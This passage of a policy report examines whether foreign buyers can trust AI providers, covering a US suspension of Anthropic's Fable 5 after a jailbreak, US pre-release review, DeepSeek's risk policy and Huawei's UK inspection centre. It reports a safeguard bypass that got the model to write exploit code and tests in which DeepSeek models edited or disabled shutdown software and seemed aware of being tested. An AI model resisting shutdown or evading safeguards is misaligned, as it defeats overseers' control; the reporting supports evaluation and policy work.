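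This may be enough for some buyers. A tax office probably worries more about leaks, which a cybersecurity standard addresses, than about biological weapons. The larger gap is that the call for proposals contains no commitment to the buyer that the service will keep running. The benefits of approval go to the seller, which may get introductions to foreign officials, faster review of export licences and referrals for federal financing, though approval doesn't guarantee an export licence.

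Companies had submitted 78 applications when the window closed on June 30, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). IANS (2026) reported in *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* that David Fogel, a Commerce official, said this was three times what the department had expected. But GPPi notes that former Commerce officials told Politico they had expected far more. The applicants were sellers, so the number is weak evidence of demand abroad.

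It is also unclear how many sales the programme will add. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn against approving deals that the industry would pursue anyway. In November, Commerce picked the programme's first 33 consortia and renamed it the American SI Exports Program (SI stands for "Super Intelligence"). Salesforce, a business software company, leads a consortium that combines its cloud, its own models and other companies' models. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, reports that Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. If it signs a contract in one of those countries next year, it will be hard to tell whether the programme helped. A second phase, which opened on November 30, lets companies apply for help with a single deal without offering all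 five layers.

### Eighteen days in June

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, who use it to defend computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. They worded their requests in a way that got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order came after the government learned of their report.

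The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern. Officials had described a possible jailbreak only verbally. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter.

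The order applied only to foreigners, but it took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. It therefore switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept working.

Anthropic complied but objected that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Testers including the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its release, and none had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were reason enough to recall a model, no frontier developer could release anything.

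The government eased the restrictions in stages. On June 26 it allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to selected cyber defenders and infrastructure providers but kept the restrictions on Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). The approved group consisted of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, eighteen days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Glasswing's foreign partners were still waiting for Mythos 5 when the controls ended, though Anthropic announced the next day that access to both models was back.

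Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to catch Amazon's technique. It blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks. It also promised to provide computing power and dedicated staff for joint research, and to work on a common industry standard. Anthropic describes all this as commitments, some of which continue earlier work, so it isn't clear which ones the government required.

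Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote on X that the government had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests. That may have reassured Americans, but a foreign ministry could reasonably ask what happens when its interests differ from America's.

### The case for stopping first and asking later

Fable 5 put very dangerous abilities behind safeguards. It uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic says can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to what it called hundreds of millions of people. It had also said that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. Three days after the release, officials learned that researchers at a major technology company had already got past part of the safeguards.

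Officials couldn't know at first how broadly the technique would work. Suppose they saw a 2% chance that attackers would turn it into a general jailbreak within two weeks and do $20 billion of damage. Waiting would then cost $400 million on average. Suspending a three-day-old model, when customers could go back to an older one, may well have cost less. Officials also had a good reason to keep quiet about the technique, since publishing it would have taught it to attackers.

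This case depends on Fable 5 giving attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere. If they could do 90% of the damage with other models, suspending Fable 5 would prevent only $40 million of expected harm. Anthropic later reported that all eight other models it tested could reproduce the code in Amazon's report, including one of its own cheapest models and Kimi K2.7, from a family of Chinese models that anyone can download. Anthropic had a lot at stake in these tests, but the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

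So a pause of a few days is easy to defend, but eighteen days is harder to justify, because anyone with accounts at several developers could have repeated the comparison over a weekend. Officials may have had evidence they couldn't share, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, though otherwise hostile, concedes that the action may have been legitimate.

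Excluding foreigners also doesn't match the danger well, since an American criminal can use a jailbreak as well as a foreign criminal can. The government probably chose this restriction because export controls regulate transfers to foreigners, and it had few other ways to stop a release within hours.

### Reactions abroad, and the missing numbers

Kerry reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for tech sovereignty, called the cut-off "another wake-up call … for Europe". Foreign diplomats had already complained to him that Project Glasswing was at first open only to American participants. Kerry, who handled the commercial fallout from the Snowden leaks, wrote that the order branded allies as adversaries and would lead them to respond in kind. The order was still in force on June 17, when G7 leaders met American AI executives in Évian, France.

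GPPi also thinks that Europe and other longstanding American partners have become more anxious about digital sovereignty. It expects any US administration to use access to advanced technology as both a reward and a threat for as long as American developers keep their lead. It says Washington could make access to its best technology conditional on buying American products at all other layers of the technology stack.

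These strong reactions aren't evidence of lost sales. Neither Kerry nor GPPi identifies a contract that a buyer cancelled or a sovereign AI project that a government funded because of the cut-off. Kerry counts 135 sovereign AI projects across 46 countries, but that is a total for 2026, and many governments had made their commitments before June. Some evidence points the other way, since Germany and the European Union signed on to Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain partnership, that same month.

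There may have been no visible damage partly because Fable 5 was only three days old. A bank that had used it since Tuesday could go back to Opus 4.8 on Friday evening and lose very little. If the government had withdrawn a model that the bank had spent a year building into its systems, the bank would have had to test everything again with the replacement. Foreign buyers therefore learned more from the June episode about what Washington can do than about how disruptive that would be.

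Anthropic could measure the effect on trust fairly well by comparing how American and foreign customers who had similar contracts before June changed their spending afterwards. If American spending on its models grew by 30% by the end of the year and foreign spending by 22%, the eight-point gap would be a rough estimate of how much the order slowed foreign spending growth. Anthropic would also have to check that the gap hadn't existed before June, and that foreign customers weren't moving to Chinese models simply because they were cheap.

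A buyer deciding what to do next needs to estimate the chance of another cut-off, but one event is very little evidence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all sold closed models since about April 2023. By the end of November 2026, they had provided a combined 132 months of service, with one order of this kind, a rate of about 0.8% per developer per month. Counting only from June 2026 gives one order in 18 months of service, or 5.6%. The firm in the earlier example gained $20 a month from renting a closed model and would lose $1,000 if it suddenly lost access, so it should stop renting when the monthly risk passes 2%. It would keep renting on the first estimate and stop on the second.

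The estimate that starts counting in the month of the order exaggerates the risk. The one that starts in 2023 probably understates it, because most of those months passed before any model could hack well enough to alarm a government. *AISN #75*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, predicts that such interventions will become more frequent as models grow more powerful.

### A voluntary review with unpublished rules

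Ten days before the cut-off, the president had signed Executive Order 14409 on how the government should examine frontier models before their release. The order required national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. A developer may ask the government whether an unreleased model meets the benchmark. If it does, the model becomes a "covered frontier model". The developer then gives the government early access for up to 30 days and works with officials to choose "trusted partners" who also get early access. Kerry writes that the limit came down from 90 days during negotiations.

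All of this is formally voluntary. According to the law firm Skadden's summary, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), the order imposes no licensing or clearance requirement and states that nothing in the relevant section authorizes a mandatory one.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 was the next test of what "voluntary" meant. On June 26, at the government's request, the company released the model only to a small group of partners and shared the list with officials. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The government cleared the wider release on July 8.

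Critics with different politics drew the same conclusion. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the system as effectively involuntary preapproval, and the left-leaning Center for American Progress called it licensing. Two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to wait. Companies often cooperate with governments for their own reasons, but given that timing, OpenAI's consent is weak evidence that a developer can safely refuse.

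Reddy, in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, writes that the government used the voluntary system to shape the release of both companies' models. This fairly describes OpenAI's case, but for Anthropic the government used export controls, a separate power. The difference matters to buyers because a clear and public review process would not have prevented the June 12 letter if Commerce could still send it under other authority.

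The government reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but still hadn't published it by October 13. On that date, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that outsiders didn't know which models the framework covers, who is allowed to read it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. The law firm Paul, Weiss points out that the government may never release the benchmarks, because they are classified.

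The last of Conner's questions matters especially to foreign governments that want to test a model before relying on it. It has a partial answer, since Britain's AI Security Institute tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November, three months after the US government reportedly finished the framework. Either the framework allows such sharing or Britain has an exception, so Brazil or Kenya can't tell from this how Washington would treat them.

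The 30-day limit may not be much of a limit either. According to an essay in Just Security, a publication on national security law, the order doesn't settle what happens when the period ends. The developer and the government could agree to keep a model among trusted partners indefinitely. A foreign company outside that group could then find that its American competitors had used a better model for months.

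Buyers have also lost a source of information. Days after the president signed the order, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models, according to the Center for AI Safety. The public learned of CAISI's good opinion of Fable 5's safeguards from Anthropic, which had an interest in sharing it. An official report would have been more persuasive and helped Anthropic more.

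### What a developer's record was worth

Anthropic had done much of what the governance view recommends. It had let two governments attack its safeguards, published a long system card and warned that jailbreaks were likely. In July it received the highest grade in the Future of Life Institute's index. None of this kept Fable 5 running on the evening of June 12. OpenAI, which received the next-highest grade, had to delay its release. On one reading, a developer's good governance can't secure a buyer's access, because the developer doesn't control whether a model is available.

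That is right, but a good record may still affect how often a government intervenes and how long it takes to relent. Anthropic could train a new classifier within the eighteen days because it already had the staff and the system to add it to. A developer with weak safeguards might have been unable to satisfy CAISI for months. One case isn't enough to test this, and the comparison with OpenAI doesn't settle it, since the two companies also had different relations with the administration. The Pentagon was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, and Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

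If cooperation with Washington protects access, foreign buyers face a trade-off. Anthropic now shows American officials its models earlier and its threat reports before publication, and it has assigned a team to government priorities. These steps make another surprise order less likely, but they also bring the company closer to the government that some of its customers are worried about.

Nationality checks could make things worse for foreign users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm note, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to identify foreign nationals. A developer with such controls could obey the next order without cutting off its American customers. In June, millions of Americans lost Fable 5 along with everyone else, which gave the government a domestic reason to resolve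 the matter quickly. An order that affected only foreign users could last much longer before officials in Washington felt much pressure to lift it. The first organizations to regain access to Mythos 5 in June were all American, which is consistent with this worry.

### What clear law could add

On the other reading, Anthropic's governance was adequate and the government's was not. Officials acted within hours under a broad power, gave no written reasons and had published no standard for when a jailbreak justifies a recall. Kerry wants Congress to replace this approach with legislation. Just after having to switch off its newest models for every customer, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

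Anthropic has also proposed grading jailbreaks on how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into a real attack, and how easy they are to discover. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. It might score higher on the third, since it seems to have required little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. A law could require officials to make an assessment like this and share it with the developer before, or very soon after, they suspend a model. Someone other than the developer would have to score the jailbreak.

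The Center for American Progress would let the government restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Its most useful point for buyers is that these checks should apply whatever legal authority the government uses. Otherwise, an official who found the new process too slow could go back to export controls.

A second essay in Just Security argues that the June order, although it disclaims mandatory licensing, creates a benchmark that a workable licensing system would need, one that can measure when a model has become dangerous. A foreign buyer may be better off with an open licensing system than with a voluntary one whose rules it can't read, because it could at least see which models were likely to be delayed and avoid relying on them in its plans.

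Law would help most by giving customers time. Suppose the government had to give 30 days' notice before a suspension, and this cut the firm's loss from $1,000 to $300. Renting would then remain worthwhile until the monthly risk reached about 6.7%, up from 2%, even if the developer's conduct and the chance of an order stayed the same.

In a real emergency, though, 30 days' notice would give attackers a month to use the jailbreak. A better rule might be to suspend the dangerous function first. Fable 5 already sent flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. If the government had told Anthropic to send all cybersecurity requests there until the review was over, customers could have kept using Fable 5 to translate contracts or summarize medical research. Some danger would have remained, because the reported problem was a way of getting past Anthropic's filters, which would have missed some requests.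 But the measure would probably have been enough for a bypass as minor as the one Anthropic described.

It is less certain that Congress would consider foreigners' interests when writing a law. Legislators answer to American voters, and a clear statute could make it easier for the government to cut off foreign customers by removing doubt about its power to do so. Court review might protect Anthropic without giving a hospital in Lisbon any right to be heard. Congress can also repeal any law it passes.

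Kerry's proposal would partly address this by having the US review leading models with trusted G7 partners and the international network of AI safety institutes. If British and Japanese officials had seen Amazon's report in June, they could have told their banks and ministries whether the danger was real without revealing the technique. They might also have said that the order was too broad, which gives Washington a reason to resist joint reviews and its customers a reason to want them.

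The episode supports the first reading more directly than the second, because it happened to a developer with a comparatively good record, and nobody has yet seen whether an American statute would restrain a president who believed that a model threatened national security. But the second reading gives developers something to ask for besides publishing more documentation of their own. A foreign buyer could judge its future access better from a published standard, a time limit on suspensions and equal treatment for allied customers than from a longer system card.

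Buyers can also reduce the risk without waiting for Congress by keeping an open-weight model as a backup. The export programme allows this, so a ministry could ask for an American open-weight model in the same package as the closed one it rents.

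## Whether Chinese developers can earn trust by publishing safety policies

The US export programme won't approve a package that contains a DeepSeek model, however well DeepSeek behaves. Many other governments distrust the Chinese state enough to be wary of any company under its authority. This makes DeepSeek a hard test of the view that good governance earns buyers' trust. If a safety policy won over such suspicious buyers, that would be strong evidence for the view. If it failed, that would be weaker evidence against it, because the same policy might still work for an American developer, which faces less suspicion.

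On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of how it manages systemic risks, meaning harms large enough to affect a whole society. The new policy allows DeepSeek to hold back the weights of its most capable models, though the company says it is still committed to open weights. DeepSeek had earlier said it publicly released all its model weights under the MIT License, which lets people use them more or less as they like. Until now, foreigners who distrusted DeepSeek could download its models instead of using its servers.

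### What DeepSeek promised

The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model, according to 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛*. Its examples include a model that copies itself, deceives people or seeks power.

In each area, DeepSeek will ask what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The answers can depend on whether people use the model through a hosted service or download it. Suppose a model can write convincing messages for a fraudster but usually refuses, and a filter on DeepSeek's server catches most of the messages it does write. The model might be safe enough as a hosted service, but someone who downloads it doesn't get the filter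 and can train away the refusals.

According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek will approve hosted access and open weights separately. It will also test the model without the server's filters before releasing any weights.

The rules for releasing weights depend on how a model compares with the strongest open-weight models and with the strongest models that developers offer only through controlled services. In each risk area, a model is L1 if it is weaker than the best open-weight model, L2 if it matches or beats that model but falls short of the frontier, and L3 if it reaches the frontier.

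DeepSeek can release L1 weights after an ordinary safety assessment. For L2, it must also carry out a "red-line analysis", which compares the remaining risk with a level DeepSeek considers intolerable, and get approval from its ethics committee. It can release L3 weights only if the analysis finds a safety margin below the red line and DeepSeek records that margin internally. If it judges the remaining risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, substitute another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

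DeepSeek, which scored 32 out of 100 in the Stanford transparency index, also promises to disclose more about its models. Each new general-purpose model will come with a model card, which is similar to a system card but shorter. The card will summarize test results, including any from outsiders, and explain why DeepSeek released the model, according to 程 (2026) in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*.

### One model through the tiers

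DeepSeek could, for example, score a new model from 0 to 100 in each area, with higher scores for more dangerous abilities. It hasn't published a scale like this, and the numbers are invented.

| Risk area | Best open-weight model | Frontier | New DeepSeek model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 80 | 70 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 55 | 75 | 50 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 50 | 65 | 40 | L1 |
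| Loss of control | 45 | 60 | 62 | L3 |

The new model averages 55.5, far below the frontier's 70, so an overall ranking would make it look unremarkable. But it has reached the frontier in one area, and DeepSeek grades each area separately to catch cases like this.

Because of its cyber score, DeepSeek has to do a red-line analysis and apply its safeguards strictly, preferring ones that still work after people download the model. Removing dangerous material from the training data would probably qualify, but a filter on DeepSeek's server would not. The company also has to consider releasing the model in stages.

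The loss-of-control score is the bigger obstacle. If DeepSeek can't show a safety margin on loss of control, it must withhold the weights, even though the model is L1 in two other areas. It could still sell hosted access if the model passed the separate assessment for that.

If a competitor released an open-weight model that scored 75 on cyberattacks, the new DeepSeek model would fall from L2 to L1 in that area, even though it would be just as good at hacking as before. DeepSeek would then no longer need a red-line analysis or a committee vote for it.

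There is a sensible reason for this, since holding back a model prevents little harm if criminals can already download a more dangerous one. But if every developer reasoned this way, each release would make the next easier to justify, and the best open-weight model could become very dangerous without any L1 release getting a closer look. DeepSeek seems aware of the problem, since it promises to record a model's cumulative contribution to a risk as well as its marginal one. It's unclear whether a bad cumulative result could stop an L1 release.

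The L1 tier may also cover most of what DeepSeek makes today. Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, tested the August version of DeepSeek's flagship model, V4 Pro. Its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found that the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight and the best proprietary models in every area tested. If DeepSeek's own comparison came out the same way, the model would be L1 in every area, and the policy's strictest rules wouldn't have affected its release.

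A careless developer in DeepSeek's position could have published the same safety policy without giving up much, so publishing it is weak evidence that DeepSeek is careful. The policy will be better evidence when it forces DeepSeek to sacrifice something valuable, such as the release of a model that could become the most downloaded in the world.

### Who checks

DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, from the company's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee can invite outside experts when it considers this necessary, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. It both carries out and oversees the policy, so it would be judging its own work on a contested release.

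DeepSeek separates the teams that evaluate models from the teams that manage releases. That should help if the evaluators can report bad news without losing their jobs. But the committee also includes people from the product team, who presumably favor release.

DeepSeek's committee is only modest evidence of good intentions. China's trial rules on ethics review in science and technology, in force since December 2023, already require organizations doing ethically sensitive AI research to have a committee of at least seven people. DeepSeek may have gone further than the rules require, but a foreign buyer can't give it much credit for having seven members.

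DeepSeek's policy relies on expert judgment and sets no numerical limits. The company also hasn't committed to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin for its strongest models. If it announced that an L3 model had an adequate margin, a buyer couldn't tell whether the model was far below the red line or the committee had drawn the line just above it. This weakness isn't specific to Chinese developers, since OpenAI leaves itself similar discretion when it decides that it has "sufficiently minimized" a risk.

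刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts whether AI companies will keep safety promises they wrote themselves when safety conflicts with profit. DeepSeek and other Chinese companies signed joint safety commitments in late 2024, well before DeepSeek published its risk management policy, when concern about risk was growing alongside the models' abilities (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

DeepSeek's policy also refers to red lines in the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, which Concordia wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute. The framework's first version, from July 2025, combined red lines with "yellow lines", lower thresholds that serve as early warnings. A shared framework makes a policy somewhat easier to check, because outsiders can ask whether DeepSeek applied the framework's red lines or quietly chose easier ones, though they would still need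 to see DeepSeek's test results to answer.

### What outsiders have found

DeepSeek paid Concordia a fee for its test that was fixed in advance and did not depend on the results. DeepSeek could not review, change or block the findings. Those terms were better than METR's for its two reviews of Anthropic's risk report, because Anthropic could redact the reviews. But METR saw internal documents, while Concordia could only query the model through an API.

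V4 Pro rewrote a script to avoid being shut down in 40% of relevant tests without guardrails and 12% with them. Attackers who adjusted their methods as they went lowered the model's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, and guardrails restored 18 to 47 points. Concordia also found that the model was safer than the version DeepSeek released in April.

DeepSeek paid for this evaluation and the results are embarrassing for it, which is a point in Concordia's favour. A second Beijing group, Fangcun AI, tested a newer and smaller model, V4.1 Flash, without funding or special access from DeepSeek. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning of imminent shutdown, but in only 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow shutdown. The tests and models differ, so the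 closeness of 39% and 40% may be a coincidence, but nothing here suggests that the paid evaluator was more lenient.

Both groups noticed that the models often seemed to recognize that they were being tested, so neither rate is a good estimate of what would happen in a bank. A bank can also reduce this danger without trusting anyone, by keeping its shutdown controls on a system the model can't edit.

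American testers have reached similar conclusions about DeepSeek's safeguards. In September 2025, CAISI reported that the most secure DeepSeek model it tested complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. The research group FAR.AI later called V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*).

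A buyer might suspect CAISI of bias, since it belongs to the department that promotes American AI abroad, and might suspect Concordia of the opposite bias. A finding of weak safeguards is therefore much more believable when both testers report it than when only one does. Letting someone publish bad news about its model was probably the most useful thing DeepSeek did for its credibility in 2026, whereas its policy only describes what the company intends to do.

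Other Chinese developers are also letting outsiders test their models. Tencent had two safety firms, Fangcun and Alice, test its Hy4 model before release in November. Cheng Yuan of Concordia, which stands to benefit from demand for independent evaluation, said that independence "is key in raising trust in evaluation results".

Companies that run DeepSeek's model themselves keep their data in-house but have to supply their own guardrails, as Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) points out. DeepSeek's hosted service includes guardrails, but it sends the customer's text to DeepSeek. A buyer who distrusts DeepSeek can therefore get both safer behaviour and safer data only by running the model itself and building good filters.

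### When the weights stay in China

A bank in São Paulo that runs DeepSeek's V4 Pro on its own machines needs fairly little from the company. The bank still has to worry about weak safeguards and hidden flaws, but it can test for some of these problems.

Suppose DeepSeek's next model is L3 and available only as a hosted service. The bank can keep using its copy of the old model or send its customers' records to DeepSeek. If the new model is worth an extra $20 a month on some task and a leak would cost $10,000, switching makes sense only if the monthly chance of a leak is below 0.2%. The bank now has to estimate that chance for the first time, and DeepSeek's policy doesn't help because it covers catastrophic misuse, not how the company handles customers' records.

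Withholding a dangerous model may protect the public very well, but it also removes the main reason buyers who distrust DeepSeek could use its models. As DeepSeek's models improve, its foreign customers will have to rely more on the company's conduct.

Even withholding a model's weights would be ambiguous evidence of caution, because a company might withhold its best models' weights in order to sell access to them. Beijing might also require companies to withhold weights, because the export controls it drafted in October would reportedly restrict the deployment of some models abroad but exempt hosted access. If DeepSeek withheld a model's weights next summer, a foreign buyer would have a hard time telling whether its ethics committee had made the decision or whether the reason was commercial or regulatory.

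Publishing its red-line analysis, with the most dangerous details removed, would help a company show that it withheld a model for safety reasons. A company that withheld a model for profit would struggle to produce test results showing a serious danger, especially if an outside evaluator could repeat the tests.

Beijing may well be tightening its control at about the time DeepSeek reaches L3. Carnegie Endowment's *China’s AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) describes a cycle in which China's leaders use technology for growth when they feel behind and reassert control when they feel strong. A model at the global frontier is the kind of success that would make them feel strong. Meinhardt and colleagues also note that government support has contributed substantially to the success of Chinese open-weight models and may not continue.

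### Objections a safety policy can't answer

Governments had objected to DeepSeek for reasons largely unrelated to the four risks in its policy. By early 2025, Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea had blocked or banned its app, mainly on government devices, and NASA and the US Navy had told staff not to use it. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* attributes the foreign restrictions to national security concerns about how the app manages data.

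Much of the concern about Chinese developers comes from China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. It requires organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work and to keep secret what they learn about it. Foreigners don't know how often officials use this power on AI companies, if they do at all. But DeepSeek can't lawfully promise customers that it would refuse a request for help from state intelligence, and it might not be allowed to tell them about one.

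Publishing safety policies can't show buyers that a Chinese developer will keep their data from the government. If Chinese law requires careful and careless developers alike to hand over data, refusing is too risky for either, so a buyer can't tell them apart on this point and has no reason to try. American companies can also receive secret demands for data, but they can challenge some of them in court.

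Political content raises a different problem, because a "safe" model in China is partly one that avoids political trouble. China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values". Jackson (2025) reports in *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China's AI Content Rules* that Huawei and Zhejiang University announced a "safe" version of a DeepSeek model in 2025 that would not generate toxic speech, incitement to illegal behaviour or "politically sensitive content". A foreign ministry reading about DeepSeek's safety work might reasonably ask whether the company means preventing harm or avoiding political topics.

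DeepSeek's new policy uses "safety" in a sense closer to the Western one. It might even cover slanted answers, if the company counted them as harmful manipulation. But a Chinese company would take a serious legal risk by publishing a test of how faithfully its model repeats the government's position on Taiwan, so buyers are unlikely to see one.

Buyers can test models for political bias themselves. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated about four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. If a model's weights are open, buyers can also retrain it to reduce the bias. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions that the original avoided, and released the result. Perplexity could do this without DeepSeek becoming more trustworthy, because DeepSeek had published the weights.

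| Objection to a DeepSeek model | What a safety policy can do | What would help more |
|---|---|---|
| Its safeguards are weak | Commit DeepSeek to testing and fixing them | Published tests by outsiders |
| Chinese officials could demand the data | Nothing | Running the weights elsewhere |
| It slants political answers | Very little | The buyer's own tests, and retraining |
| Someone planted a hidden flaw in it | Very little | Better methods for inspecting weights |
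| DeepSeek may not release the next version | Make the decision more predictable | A second supplier |

Open weights only partly solve the problem, because a model may still have a hidden flaw. For this reason, a defence ministry may refuse to run a Chinese model even on a computer with no internet connection. That seems reasonable for a system that helps defend a country, but the same rule would be burdensome for a museum that wants to translate its labels.

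### Evidence that anyone changed course

DeepSeek's safety policy is too new to have changed a procurement rule, since such rules are unlikely to change within months. An earlier privacy dispute provides better evidence. In February 2025, DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea on the advice of the country's privacy regulator. The app returned in April, after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy.

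So a Chinese developer can reverse a foreign restriction by changing a written policy. But the regulator had specific complaints, could check whether DeepSeek had dealt with them, and could keep the app out of a valuable market. None of these conditions applies to DeepSeek's safety policy. No foreign government had told DeepSeek it would buy the model if the company set up an ethics committee. The return of a consumer app doesn't show that South Korean ministries came to trust DeepSeek with their own files.

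Many buyers evidently didn't wait for a safety policy. According to Fangcun, V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in the week after its October release. Buyers chose it seven weeks before DeepSeek published its policy, while independent testers were finding serious faults in the model. Some buyers may have weighed the risks carefully, but the episode fits the capability view better than the governance view.

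Other buyers may not know that they are using a Chinese model. *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* (Hodge, 2026) reports that regulators worry companies are exposing themselves to risk by adopting "open-source" software that relies heavily on Chinese AI. A company that doesn't know it is using DeepSeek can't decide whether to trust DeepSeek's governance.

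The buyers most likely to respond fall between these groups and the governments that have already banned DeepSeek. A hospital group in Malaysia, for example, might be willing to run a Chinese model on its own machines and mainly want to know how it behaves without guardrails. A model card with honest results from tests without guardrails would help the group decide what filters to build. DeepSeek has promised to run these tests and summarize the results. The first model cards under its new policy will show whether the summary is detailed enough for such a buyer to use.

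## What happened when earlier technology exporters opened themselves to inspection

DeepSeek lets outsiders test its models, but no foreign government has inspectors reading its code. Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephone and internet equipment, went much further. In November 2010 it opened a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where engineers with British security clearance examined its source code at Huawei's expense. Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, later opened code-review rooms in several countries. American cloud companies published counts of the secret orders they received, and aircraft makers have worked under government inspectors for decades. Enough time has passed in these cases to see what buyers did afterwards.

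### Huawei's centre in Banbury

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) had about 40 staff. All of them needed the same security clearance as British intelligence officers, and one recruit who failed the vetting had to leave. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, approved the list of products to examine. From 2014, a board oversaw the work, with the NCSC's chief executive as chair and a Huawei executive as deputy chair. Ernst & Young checked each year that the centre could operate independently of Huawei's headquarters.

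When the engineers found a flaw, they told the NCSC, the affected network operators and Huawei at the same time. In rare cases, including one in 2019, they withheld the details from Huawei until British networks had protected themselves. So Huawei couldn't hide the results, even though it paid for the inspection. RUSI's *The UK's New Way on Huawei* suggests that Britain may have scrutinized Huawei more closely than any other supplier.

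According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019), the centre examined 39 products in 2018 and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues. Many were elementary, such as default passwords, and some serious ones had survived from earlier versions. The NCSC blamed poor engineering for the defects and did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them.

The inspectors also struggled to confirm that they were reading the right code. Programmers write source code, which other software turns into the binary that runs on the equipment. If the inspectors could build the same binary from the source in front of them, they would know that it matched what British networks were running. Huawei's build process was too disorderly for this. Huawei submitted four products for the test, and by early 2019 the work had mostly exposed further flaws in the process. Buyers of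 hosted AI models have much the same difficulty confirming that the model they are using is the one that was inspected.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) states that the centre had matched eight product builds by the end of 2019. That year the centre also found critical vulnerabilities in broadband equipment, and Huawei introduced another major fault when it fixed them. Huawei had promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering, which the board had described as a budget for activities not yet specified. The board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) credited Huawei with sustained progress on specific faults but found no overall improvement.

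The board repeatedly said it could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks. It could give even that only because the centre's work had made the defects fairly well understood.

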